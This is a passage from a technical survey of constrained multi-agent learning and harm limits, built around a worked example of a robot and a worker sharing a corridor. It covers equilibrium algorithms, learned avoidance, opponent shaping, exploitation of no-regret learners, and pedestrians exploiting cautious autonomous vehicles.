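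If the agents don't know how the environment works, they need enough samples to estimate each best response. How many they need depends on the smallest safety margin that an agent can secure for itself, whatever the others do. In the corridor this margin is 0.1, since either agent can bring harm to zero by staying out. If a simulator can produce transitions from any state, halving the margin roughly quadruples the main part of the number of samples needed. Without a simulator, the agents can still explore safely with high probability, but each time an agent learns, it must already know a policy that stays within the limit by some margin.

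Alatur and colleagues tested CA-CMPG on a four-by-four grid, where two agents had the same target and each received the sum of both agents' rewards. Sharing a cell counted as a collision, except at the start and the target. The limit was 0.1 expected collisions over six steps. The agents began with no collisions and ended with a 10% chance of one, almost reaching the limit. Solving the problem by adding a penalty for collisions to the reward could instead produce a policy that always led to a collision.

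In the corridor, taking turns would not keep harm within the limit if only the robot is responsible. At (0.2, 0.5), the worker's best response is to enter every time, which doubles the expected harm to 0.2. The guarantee holds only if the worker refuses that improvement.

#### Learning at the same time

CA-CMPG needs a coordinator because the agents take turns updating. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* introduces iProxCMPG, which lets all agents update at once. Each agent sees the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common harm cost, but not the other agents' actions.

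After each set of episodes, the agents check whether the estimated harm is below the limit, allowing for a safety margin and a small tolerance. If it is, each agent changes its policy to increase its own reward; otherwise, they all change their policies to reduce harm. An extra term keeps each agent close to its policy from the previous stage. Because the agents all observe the same harm, they can switch between the two goals without exchanging messages.

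This rule wouldn't work if each agent had its own private harm cost, since no agent could tell whether the others' limits were being met. The agents also have to coordinate by running the same algorithm and, at the end of each stage, selecting their policies from the same randomly chosen step.

In one experiment, two, four or eight factories chose between clean and dirty production. A factory earns 2 from clean production and 4 from dirty production, but every factory pays a tax of 4 whenever the environment is polluted. The constraint limited the number of clean choices to guarantee enough output. The learners converged to an equilibrium that approximately met this constraint. The same procedure could handle a limit on harm, but this experiment did not test whether it prevents harm.

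Jordan and Kamgarpour offer a way to stay within the limits throughout, though only for potential games without changing states. Each agent adds a term to its reward that falls towards minus infinity as the agents approach a limit. With a single harm limit, agent i maximises

Jᵢ + η log(d − J_c),

where η sets the strength of this barrier. Suppose the worker enters 20% of the time and the corridor robot uses this objective. With η = 0.1, the robot stops increasing x when expected harm reaches 0.09. With η = 0.01, it stops at 0.099. The closer the agents get to the limit, the smaller the steps they take.

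In one simulation, two cooperating players had to keep x₁x₂ at or below 0.15, a limit of the same form as the corridor's. In another, five players routed traffic through a network with limited capacity. Both groups stayed within their limits at every step and approached an equilibrium. The simulations used exact gradients, which real learners have to estimate.

The barrier can't protect against another agent that changes its behavior faster than the algorithm allows for. If the robot has settled at an expected harm of 0.099 and the worker suddenly enters twice as often, expected harm doubles to 0.198. This puts the robot outside the feasible set, where log(d − J_c) is undefined.

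| Method | Who updates | What each agent needs | Does the limit hold during learning? | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-CMPG, by Alatur and colleagues | One agent at a time | Its own rewards, the cost function, and a turn-taking arrangement | Yes, with suitable solvers, though only with high probability if the environment is unknown | About 8 times as many samples with a simulator, 32 times without one |
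| iProxCMPG | All at once | The state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost | Not guaranteed | About 128 times as many samples |
| Log barrier, by Jordan and Kamgarpour | All at once | Exact gradients of its own reward and the shared cost, and the current cost | Yes | About 8 times as many updates |

All three methods need a feasible starting policy, and the last two need a strictly feasible one. CA-CMPG stops at an approximate equilibrium, whereas the other two are guaranteed only to reach one at some point during training. A company that installs the latest policy from iProxCMPG would therefore still need to check whether it is an approximate equilibrium.

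Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, extend the definition to games that fit it only roughly, by allowing Φ to predict each agent's gain with an error of up to α. They show that an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies exists whenever a feasible stationary policy does. If a policy maximises Φ under a shared limit, no agent can gain more than α by changing its own policy within that limit. For the corridor, the smallest achievable α is 2, because the total discrepancy of 8 has to be spread over four changes of policy. The robot gains exactly 2 by going instead of yielding, so a designer would learn very little from such a guarantee.

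### A disputed case for prices

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, return to penalties. They claim that the duality gap disappears if each agent can stay strictly within the limit, whatever the others do. If this were right, a designer could solve a series of ordinary potential games with rewards r − λc, adjusting the penalty weight λ between games.

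But the counterexample from Alatur and colleagues meets this condition. Either agent can bring harm to zero by always choosing the first action, which leaves a margin of 0.5 under the limit, yet the gap of about 0.41 remains. Repeating the game with discounting doesn't remove the gap either, because Feng and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state.

The way they write the problem may be part of the explanation. Their formula for the price bound takes the maximum over a set they defined earlier to contain only policies within the limit. Over that set, the bound is lowest at a price of zero, where it equals the best feasible value, so there is trivially no gap. However, their algorithm solves games in which agents may also choose policies that break the limit, and in those games the condition doesn't rule out a gap.

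In the counterexample, if the agents always find the best joint policy for the current Lagrange multiplier and the step size is constant, the multiplier ends up alternating around 1, as it did around 2 for the beam robots, and about half of all rounds break the limit. Feng and colleagues choose their final policy at random from these rounds, so it would have about a 50% chance of breaking the limit. They also propose giving later rounds more weight, but this doesn't help if those rounds keep alternating too.

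Their test for the safety condition is useful even if the duality result fails. To check whether agent i can stay within the limit, the designer combines all the other agents into one opponent that maximises harm while agent i minimises it. If the resulting harm is below the limit, agent i has a policy that stays within the limit whatever the others do, and the designer can use that policy as a fallback. For the corridor robot, the policy is to yield every time. However, the combined opponent's number of possible actions grows quickly as agents are added.

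### A solution that changes over time

Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty on constraint costs, may still work if the solution doesn't have to be a single fixed policy. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) uses the current multipliers to define an unconstrained "Lagrangian game". The agents find an equilibrium of this game, simulate it for a fixed number of steps, adjust the multipliers according to the constraint costs, and repeat with the new game. The paper's main result is that the sequence of solutions forms a nonstationary Nash solution to the original game, in which the policies change over time.

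*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to agents that each have their own constraints. Each agent keeps its own multipliers and adjusts them from local observations, even though other agents' actions affect its costs. This is closer to the case of a robot responsible for harm to a worker. The paper reports convergence to a feasible nonstationary equilibrium.

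In the counterexample above, such a sequence would alternate between a harmless policy and one that causes twice the permitted harm. It would earn about 3.5 per round, more than any fixed pair of independent policies. However, it would meet the limit only on average, as the beam robots do when they take turns.

The method behaves differently in the corridor, where the only equilibrium when the penalty for harm is zero is for the robot to go and the worker to take the detour. No harm occurs, so the penalty never rises. Each round begins with an equilibrium in which the worker has already adapted, so the penalty never accounts for the collisions from which the worker learned to stay away.

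### Directly opposed rewards

Equilibria are comparatively easy to compute in ordinary two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. But Jordan and Kamgarpour note that computing them becomes intractable when each player has separate limits that depend on the other's choices, even if the rewards have a convenient shape. It remains tractable if the players share the limits and the feasible set is convex.

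Regret guarantees exist for zero-sum constrained Markov games in which players learn over many episodes. Regret is the total loss compared with a suitable benchmark, and a corresponding bound applies to the total violation, which is the total harm above the limit. Both bounds typically grow in proportion to √T over T episodes, so the bound on average violation per episode shrinks with more training, but the total violation can keep growing. For example, if the total violation is at most √T, it could reach 100 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01 per episode, and 1,000 after a million episodes, an average of 0.001.

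Few protected agents are in a zero-sum game with the agent that might hurt them. In the corridor, the robot and the worker would both rather avoid some outcomes, such as the robot yielding while the worker detours, because then neither gets to use the corridor.

### Following a mediator's recommendations

Letting agents coordinate through a mediator also makes the problem easier. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. No agent can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light is the standard example.

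*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) combines this idea with a separate penalty weight for each agent. Once the weights are fixed, a "referee" recommends actions to the agents in every state. Each agent's recommended action must be a best response to what it expects the others to do, with the penalty for breaking its limits included in its reward.

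Chen, Ma and Zhou extend correlated equilibrium to constrained Markov games and show that one can be found in polynomial time. The duality gap also disappears because the agents' actions may be correlated, as in a team with a shared coin. Their primal-dual algorithm reduces constraint violation at a rate of 1/√T, so it meets the limits only in the long run and may break them during training.

A mediator could help both agents in the corridor do better than in the equilibrium at (0.25, 0.4). Suppose it recommends "go" and "detour" half the time, "yield" and "enter" 40% of the time, and "go" and "enter" the remaining 10%. Expected harm is then 0.1, and each agent earns 1.2 on average.

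Both the worker and the robot have reason to obey. A worker told to enter knows that the robot goes in a fifth of such cases, and entering is worthwhile when that share is below a quarter. A worker told to detour knows that the robot is coming. The robot would like to go more often, but if it went when told to yield, it would hit the worker and harm would exceed the limit. It could offset the added harm by sometimes yielding when told to go, but it would lose at least as much as it gained.

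The mediator deliberately includes collisions 10% of the time because a robot that only seeks reward would not obey a mediator that avoided them entirely. If the mediator recommended "go" and "detour" half the time and "yield" and "enter" the other half, there would be no collisions as long as the robot obeyed. But the robot could earn 0.2 more on average by ignoring one in five of its "yield" recommendations, because the resulting collisions would still be within the limit of 0.1.

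This also makes constrained correlated equilibria different from ordinary ones. In an unconstrained game, tossing a public coin to choose between two Nash equilibria always gives a correlated equilibrium. In the corridor it does not, because a fair coin between (0.1, 1) and (1, 0) gives average harm of only 0.05, and the robot can gain by using up the rest of the harm its limit allows. Chen, Ma and Zhou likewise find that limits fundamentally change the structure of an agent's profitable deviations from its recommendations.

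To avoid planned collisions, the company could set the limit to zero or program the robot to obey the mediator. A light at the corridor entrance could then let the robot and the worker take turns without colliding, as long as the worker obeys it too.

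## When the protected agent's behaviour shifts: broken limits, learned avoidance and steering

A harm limit has to work while the agents are still learning, as well as at an equilibrium, where learning can stop. In the corridor, the worker may enter more often and raise harm above the limit. The worker may also stop using the corridor, so that recorded harm falls to zero only because nobody is there to be hit. Some learning methods let a robot predict how the worker will learn, and such a robot can gain by driving the worker away.

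### When the worker enters more often

Suppose the worker enters half the time while the robot trains, so the robot settles on x = 0.2. Entering then gives the worker a reward of 1.4, compared with 1 for the detour, so the worker gradually starts to enter every time. Expected harm doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, even though the robot's policy is frozen.

The breach lasts until the company retrains the robot against y = 1, which lowers x to 0.1 and returns expected harm to the limit. Entering then gives the worker a payoff of 2.2, so the worker has no reason to change again.

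*Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) measured how a policy fitted to one opponent performs against another that keeps learning. Two agents control different parts of one simulated body, either a swimmer or an ant. The first earns reward for moving the body forward and the other for moving it backward. The first agent adapts to an unfamiliar opponent using ten recorded episodes, or 5,000 steps. Meanwhile, a copy of that opponent keeps training to beat the adapting agent.

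Shen and How scored adaptation against the first opponent and robustness against the second. They set the scales with two reference agents: one trained directly against the first opponent, which scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, and one trained against a varied group of earlier opponents, which scores the reverse.

| How the agent modelled its opponent | Adaptation (swimmer, ant) | Robustness (swimmer, ant) |
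|---|---|---|
| From the recordings, with no tie to the group | 0.67, 0.76 | −0.92, −0.60 |
| From the recordings, but kept close to the group | 0.50, 0.60 | 1.01, 0.79 |

When its model was not kept close to the group, the agent was less robust than even the reference agent that had trained directly against the first opponent. Keeping the model close to the group made the agent far more robust, though it adapted somewhat less. A robot trained only on records of a worker who enters half the time is in a similar position to the first agent in the table. The comparison is limited because Shen and How used directly opposed rewards and no harm limit, and their second opponent was trying to do damage, whereas the worker only wants to get through the corridor. Their results suggest that a closely fitted policy is fragile, but they did not estimate how far harm would exceed a limit.

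### When the worker learns to stay away

Now suppose the worker enters only 20% of the time during training, so the robot settles on x = 0.5. Entering then has an average payoff of −1, and the worker learns to take the detour every time. Expected harm drops to zero even though the robot hasn't changed. When the company retrains the robot, the harm allowance is entirely unused, so the robot raises x to 1.

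The worker ends up earning 1 per encounter, compared with 2.2 in the equilibrium where the worker uses the corridor. Leaving was still sensible, because a worker who enters 20% of the time with x = 0.5 earns only 0.6. The company would record harm falling from 0.1 to 0 and the robot's reward rising from 1 to 2, which both look like improvements unless it also records the avoidance cost.

The usual training methods don't correct this. A Lagrange multiplier would fall to zero. The robot's data also become useless for judging risk, because every value of x produces zero harm when the worker is never there.

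A worker who learns only from their own trips gets no new information about the corridor after they stop using it. If the company later reprogrammed the robot to yield 90% of the time, the worker could keep taking the detour indefinitely.

Occasional test entries don't necessarily help. With x = 1, a worker who enters 5% of the time gets hit on every entry, and each entry costs 6 compared with the detour. Expected harm is 0.05, which is within the limit, so the robot has no reason to yield. If the worker enters more than 10% of the time, the robot must start yielding, but up to 40% it still goes too often for entering to be worthwhile. To win the corridor back, the worker would have to enter more than 40% of the time until the robot retrained. At 50%, this would mean earning −2 per encounter in the meantime. (A worker might accept that loss on purpose in order to make the robot cautious.)

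### Why the outcome turns on 40%

The robot goes as often as the limit allows, so x = 0.1/y whenever y is at least 0.1. The worker gains by entering only if x is below 0.25. These two conditions meet at y = 0.4, where x = 0.25.

Above 40%, more entries make the robot yield more, which makes entering more attractive. Below 40%, fewer entries let the robot go more often, which discourages the worker from entering. The equilibrium at (0.25, 0.4) is therefore unstable, because a small change in either direction keeps growing.

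The table follows two workers with different starting habits. Each week, the worker changes y by a tenth of the difference in average reward between entering and taking the detour, keeping it between 0 and 1. The company then retrains the robot against the new y. The table lists y and expected harm at the end of the week.

| Week | x, first worker (y starts at 0.5) | y | Harm | x, second worker (y starts at 0.35) | y | Harm |
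|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.540 | 0.108 | 0.286 | 0.321 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.592 | 0.110 | 0.311 | 0.273 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.657 | 0.111 | 0.367 | 0.179 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.735 | 0.112 | 0.559 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.136 | 0.826 | 0.112 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the first worker, each retraining brings harm back to the limit, but the worker then enters more often and pushes harm above it again within the week. This continues for seven weeks, with harm exceeding the limit by at most about 12%. Without retraining, the excess would grow to 100% and stay there. With the second worker, harm is below the limit at the end of every week, and the worker has left the corridor by the end of the fourth week.

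With a harm limit of d, the robot uses x = d/y, so the dividing line is at y = 4d. A limit of 0.05 would move it to 20%, so a worker who enters 35% of the time would keep the corridor. At a limit of 0.25 or more, every worker who enters less than 100% of the time would leave. A stricter limit therefore makes learned avoidance less likely but does not remove the avoidance equilibrium.

But a stricter limit can be exceeded by a larger factor. If the worker's entry rate during training is slightly above the dividing line, x is just below 0.25. When the worker then starts entering every time, harm under a frozen policy rises to almost 0.25, whatever the limit was. That is nearly 2.5 times a limit of 0.1 and nearly 25 times a limit of 0.01.

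All of this assumes that the robot reaches its limit before the worker reacts. If it doesn't, the outcome also depends on who learns faster. Suppose the robot starts at x = 0.1 and the worker at y = 0.2, so expected harm is only 0.02. A fast-learning robot would raise x to 0.5 before the worker noticed, and the worker would then leave. A fast-learning worker would find that entering yields 2.2 and would raise y to 1 first. The robot would then be at its limit and have to stay at x = 0.1.

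### Robots that anticipate learning

So far, the robot has driven the worker away without predicting anything. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what others learn. A LOLA learner raises the return it expects after the other agent's next learning step, whereas an ordinary learner raises its return against that agent's current policy.

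For a robot with return J₁ and a worker with return J₂, the LOLA update is

x ← x + δ[∂J₁/∂x + η · (∂J₁/∂y) · (∂²J₂/∂x∂y)],

where δ is the robot's step size and η is the worker's. The first term is the ordinary gradient, which is the slope of the robot's return as x changes. The second term multiplies how much the robot gains from a change in the worker's policy by how strongly the robot can influence that change.

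Foerster and colleagues did not study harm limits, but applying their rule to the corridor gives a worrying result. The robot's reward is 2x, which doesn't depend on y, so without a limit the second term is zero and the robot has no reason to influence the worker. With a price λ on harm, the robot's objective becomes 2x − λ(xy − 0.1), and it now gains whenever the worker enters less. The worker's expected reward is 1 + y(2 − 8x), so raising x discourages entry. The update becomes

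x ← x + δ[2 − λy + 8ηλx].

The term 8ηλx is positive whenever harm is penalised. With x = 0.2, y = 0.5, λ = 5 and η = 0.1, a robot that learns in the ordinary way has a gradient of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and yields more often. The LOLA term adds 0.8, which raises the gradient to 0.3. The robot then goes more often, because this makes the worker less likely to enter next time.

At x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, the total is 2 + 0.2λ, so raising the penalty weight λ now makes the robot more aggressive. The penalty was meant to make the robot yield, but a robot that can predict the worker's learning avoids the penalty more effectively by frightening the worker away than by yielding.

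#### Shaping can also help the other agent

In the original experiments, LOLA usually made both agents better off. Foerster and colleagues tested it on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent remembers only the previous round. Each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

Two ordinary learners averaged −1.99 each, close to what constant betrayal would earn. When one switched to LOLA, it earned −1.28 and the ordinary learner earned −1.54, so the agent being influenced also gained, though less than the LOLA agent. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each. They mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move.

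A second game, the Coin Game, has something closer to a harm cost. A red agent and a blue agent earn 1 point for each red or blue coin they collect, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were of their own colour, so they harmed each other less even with no limit on harm. This share fell to about 60% when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

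Unlike the robot and the worker in the corridor, these agents could reward and punish each other, and restraint by one made restraint more rewarding for the other. The corridor robot can gain only from the worker's absence, not from cooperation.

LOLA also relies on the other agent being an ordinary learner with a known step size. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape others without adapting to being shaped in return. It also reports that LOLA can move agents away from stable points that ordinary learning would preserve. At the corridor equilibrium (0.1, 1) with λ = 2, for example, an ordinary robot's gradient is zero, but the LOLA term is positive, so the robot goes more often and breaks the limit. The robot expects the worker to enter less, but entering still yields 2.2, so the worker continues to enter every time. With η = 0.1, λ has to rise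 to about 2.17 to keep the robot at x = 0.1.

### What a robot can gain from a no-regret learner

LOLA uses a detailed model of one learning rule. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies what one player, the optimiser, can gain from playing against any no-regret learner. Such a learner's average regret per round, compared with always taking its best single action, shrinks towards zero whatever the other player does.

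Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the highest average reward a player can get by publicly committing to one policy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the other player choose a best response. The definition breaks ties between best responses in the committed player's favour. Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an optimiser can get at least this value, less an arbitrarily small amount, against any no-regret learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) notes that the optimiser can do this by playing its Stackelberg policy in every round.

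In the corridor, the robot does best by committing to go every time, which earns it 2 and keeps the worker out. The robot can reach this learned-avoidance outcome without tricks or any model of how the worker learns.

The collisions from which the worker learns to stay away may also fit within the limit. When the robot always goes, each entry adds 6 to the worker's regret relative to the detour. If the worker's total regret after T encounters is at most 6√T, the worker enters at most √T times. Over 10,000 encounters, that is at most 100 entries, so the average harm is at most 0.01.

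A discounted limit gives more weight to these early collisions. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.1 per encounter corresponds to a discounted total of 10. If the worker enters in each of the first 100 encounters, the discounted harm is about 63, well over the limit. But ten collisions at the start total about 9.6, so the robot could still drive away a worker who learns to stay out after ten collisions without exceeding the limit.

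#### Learning rules that limit exploitation

Deng and colleagues also found that an optimiser can't do better than the Stackelberg value in a constant-sum game, or when the learner has only two actions, as the corridor worker does. In other games, where the learner has three or more actions, whether the optimiser can do better depends on the learning rule.

Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best record so far. One example is multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that have given high rewards. Deng and colleagues show how an optimiser can exploit such a learner in the following game. The first number in each cell is the optimiser's reward, the second is the learner's, and ε is a small positive number.

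| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. To earn more, the optimiser plays Top for the first half of the game, and the learner settles on Left. The optimiser then switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, so its total soon falls below Right's. Middle would earn 1 per round, but its losses from the first half keep its total below zero until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and the optimiser earns 2 per round, which brings its overall average to about 1.

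The learner has almost no ordinary regret, because no single action would have earned noticeably more over the whole game. But whenever it played Right, it should have played Middle. Swap regret captures this kind of mistake by measuring how much the learner would have gained by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimiser can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. Any no-regret learner with only two actions already has this property.

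This protection can be slow to take effect, because the optimiser's advantage may disappear very slowly as swap regret falls (*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, 2026). It also needs stronger conditions in games with private information or several successive moves. An encounter in a real corridor has successive moves, since the robot and the worker see each other approaching and can change course.

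A learner's low swap regret can even help an optimiser that doesn't know its best commitment in advance. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs a game with M actions in which an optimiser needs polynomially many rounds in M to learn the Stackelberg outcome against any no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially many against mean-based learners.

For harm limits, the more serious problem is that these guarantees cap the optimiser's reward at the Stackelberg value but don't ensure a good outcome for the learner. The corridor robot earns its Stackelberg value by driving the worker away. No-regret learning guarantees the worker a long-run average reward of at least about 1, but the detour always gives that much. Regret is measured against the moves the robot actually made, so it doesn't count the reward that the worker could have earned with a more considerate robot.

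#### Several workers

An optimiser facing several learners may earn less than its Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners. The learners' choices can become correlated over time, so the optimiser can count only on a lower value that allows for this correlation.

The learners can lose protection too. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, call a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if, in the long run, the optimiser can't do better by changing its policy as they learn than by committing to a fixed one. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it also has no swap regret. But a group of learners can be jointly manipulable even if each has low swap regret.

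Collina and colleagues built algorithms that protect the whole group, but the learners must coordinate to use them and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that no group of polynomial-time algorithms can combine joint protection with no regret in every game, unless all problems in PPAD have fast randomised solutions.

Joint non-manipulability would, for example, prevent a robot from profiting by yielding for a month to attract workers and then changing its behaviour. It wouldn't prevent the robot from always going, because that is already a fixed policy.

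### Steering with payments

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies steering as a goal in itself. In it, an optimiser tries to lead a learner to the Stackelberg equilibrium. The paper measures success by Stackelberg regret, which compares the optimiser's reward with the Stackelberg value. It doesn't assume that a learner who is indifferent between two actions will choose the one the optimiser prefers. In the corridor, a robot at exactly x = 0.25 couldn't count on the worker staying away, so it would have to go slightly more often to keep the corridor clear.

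Steering can also serve a third party's aims. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), a mediator influences no-regret learners through recommendations and payments. The mediator doesn't know what the learners want and sees only the outcome of each round.

The mediator first learns the learners' preferences by offering payments. In the simplest case, it pays a learner a fixed amount for one action over many rounds. If the learner chooses that action at least three quarters of the time, the payment is enough, or nearly enough, to offset the action's disadvantage. If the learner chooses it no more than a quarter of the time, the payment is too small or barely enough. Repeating this with different amounts narrows the estimate of the disadvantage. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many rounds.

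A company could use this idea to estimate avoidance cost. It could have the robot always yield and offer the worker money to take the detour. The worker would start accepting at about 2, the avoidance cost of giving up the corridor. However, the method assumes that learners keep separate memories for each test, which a person might not do.

After learning the players' preferences, Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator steers them towards the equilibrium it prefers. The payments can shrink over time because each player eventually does best by following the recommendations, even without payment. The bound on average payments falls roughly as 1/T^(1/8) over T rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds. The bound on the mediator's own shortfall falls faster, at about 1/T^(1/4).

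Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method in 20 runs of Stag Hunt, a two-player coordination game, and ten runs of a simplified form of poker. In Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares is safer for a player who can't rely on the other. The players began following recommendations after the first few updates, but the recommendations took much longer to reach the best outcome. In the poker game, average payments and the mediator's shortfall decreased over 50,000 rounds after an unsettled start.

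A building manager might try using such payments to bring the worker back to the corridor. Without a harm limit, the robot always earns more by going, so the manager would have to keep paying the robot's operator for every yield. With the limit, the equilibrium at (0.1, 1) exists, and temporary payments might be enough to reach it. The manager would have to lower x first, because paying the worker to enter while x is still 1 would cause a collision every time. Yorulmaz and Başar's model has no harm limit, so their bounds don't count collisions along the way.

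## When the protected agent learns to take advantage of the limit

A worker who knows about the harm limit can predict how the robot will react. If the worker enters the corridor more often, the robot has to enter less often to keep expected harm at 0.1. The worker can therefore gain by entering in situations they would otherwise avoid. This is the reverse of learned avoidance, in which the robot ends up with the corridor.

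### How the limit rewards persistence

Without a limit, the robot always goes, so the worker takes the detour and nobody gets hurt. Entering more often wouldn't help the worker, because the robot would still go.

With a limit of 0.1, a worker who keeps entering can bring the robot down to the equilibrium at x = 0.1. Compared with having no limit, the robot's reward falls from 2 to 0.2, the worker's rises from 1 to 2.2, and expected harm rises from 0 to 0.1. The worker, who is the protected agent, is much better off despite the increase in harm.

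Persistence pays because the robot does all the adjusting. Once y is above 0.1, the robot keeps x at 0.1/y, so the worker's average reward is

1 + y(2 − 8 · 0.1/y) = 0.2 + 2y.

Each extra entry is worth 2 to the worker and causes no extra collisions on average. Economists call this moral hazard, where people take more risks because somebody else bears the consequences.

The formula leaves out what the worker loses before the robot adjusts. Suppose the robot starts at x = 1 and the company retrains it after every 100 encounters. A worker who enters every time suffers 100 collisions and falls 600 behind before the first retraining, then needs another 500 encounters to break even. Entering half the time at first, and every time after that, halves the initial loss and shortens the wait to about 320 encounters. But no sensible person would accept 50 collisions for the use of a corridor. Insisting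 is much more attractive if the robot reacts within the encounter, like a car that brakes when it detects somebody in its path.

A worker who can anticipate the robot's learning has a further reason to insist. Applied to the worker instead of the robot, the LOLA update is

y ← y + δ[2 − 8x + 8ηλy],

where δ is now the worker's step size, η is the robot's, and λ is the price on harm in the robot's objective. At x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, the ordinary gradient, 2 − 8x, is −0.4, so an ordinary learner would enter less. With λ = 5 and η = 0.1, the last term adds 2, and the worker enters more in order to make the robot back off. Without a limit, λ is zero and this term disappears. Raising λ to make the robot more careful gives the worker a stronger reason to get in its way. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) warns that learners with this kind of foresight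 readily exploit agents with simpler learning rules.

### What happens as the limit approaches zero

The first row of the table gives the outcome without a limit. The others give the equilibrium in which the worker always enters.

| Harm limit | How often the robot goes | Expected harm | Robot's reward | Worker's reward | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
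| 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Tightening the limit reduces harm again, but it also makes insisting more rewarding. At a limit of zero, even a worker who enters one time in a hundred brings the robot to a complete stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) discuss this as the Freezing Robot Problem, in which a robot that always gives way makes little or no progress because people learn to push in front of it.

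The sum of the two rewards returns to 3 when the limit is zero. The corridor is worth 2 to either agent, so this limit only transfers that amount from the robot to the worker. At looser limits, the only loss in total reward comes from collisions.

A stricter limit also attracts people who have less to gain. Suppose a clear corridor is worth v to somebody, instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. Entering is worthwhile for them if

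x < (v − 1)/(v + 5).

For v = 1.1, the threshold is about 0.016. At a limit of 0.1, this person leaves the robot alone. At a limit of 0.01, their best choice is to enter every time. They gain about 0.04 per encounter, and the robot loses 1.98.

### Pedestrians and the game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both do far worse. The corridor without a limit is similar, except that the robot loses nothing in a collision. The limit gives the robot a reason to avoid collisions too, and whichever agent can convincingly refuse to give way then gets the corridor.

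*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how pedestrians would behave around self-driving cars. Millard-Ball explains the reasoning in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). On most streets today, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they would come off worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car is never drunk and follows the law, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has enough distance to brake. Millard-Ball expects this to slow self-driving cars down in dense cities and to shift some trips to walking and cycling. Self-driving cars might also cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

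This prediction comes from a model and depends on pedestrians recognising which cars are cautious. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that pedestrians may not be able to do this while both kinds of car share the road. Suppose the worker in the corridor example meets many robots that look alike, some of which go 10% of the time and some of which always go. Entering benefits the worker only if more than five sixths of the robots are the cautious kind.

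*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compares the two kinds of car by simulating the same game with different settings. Simulated pedestrians crossed more often in front of the automated car, which tended to slow down for them. Because the modellers chose the settings, the result shows that the argument is consistent but is not evidence that people behave this way.

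#### Why a small threat of collision remains

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models the approach to the crossing as well as the final decision. In its game, Sequential Chicken, two agents move towards the same point on a grid. At each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. An agent loses utility by arriving late and loses much more by colliding. Working backwards from the possible endings gives the best choice at every pair of positions.

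Fox and colleagues found that if the agents can signal their intentions only through their positions, the best play for both includes some chance of a collision. A one-turn version shows why. Suppose yielding delays an agent by one second, and a crash is as bad for each agent as a 100-second delay. If the car goes with probability q, the pedestrian loses the equivalent of 100q seconds on average by going and one second by yielding, so the two choices are equally good when q = 0.01. If both go with this probability, they crash on average once in 10,000 encounters. If the car never goes, the pedestrian can always go without risk.

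The worse a collision would be for the worker, the smaller the threat the robot needs to keep the worker out. In the corridor, the robot has to go more than 25% of the time. If the worker's reward in a collision were −1,000 instead of −5, going 0.2% of the time would be enough. A limit of 0.1 would allow that threat, but a limit of 0.001 would not.

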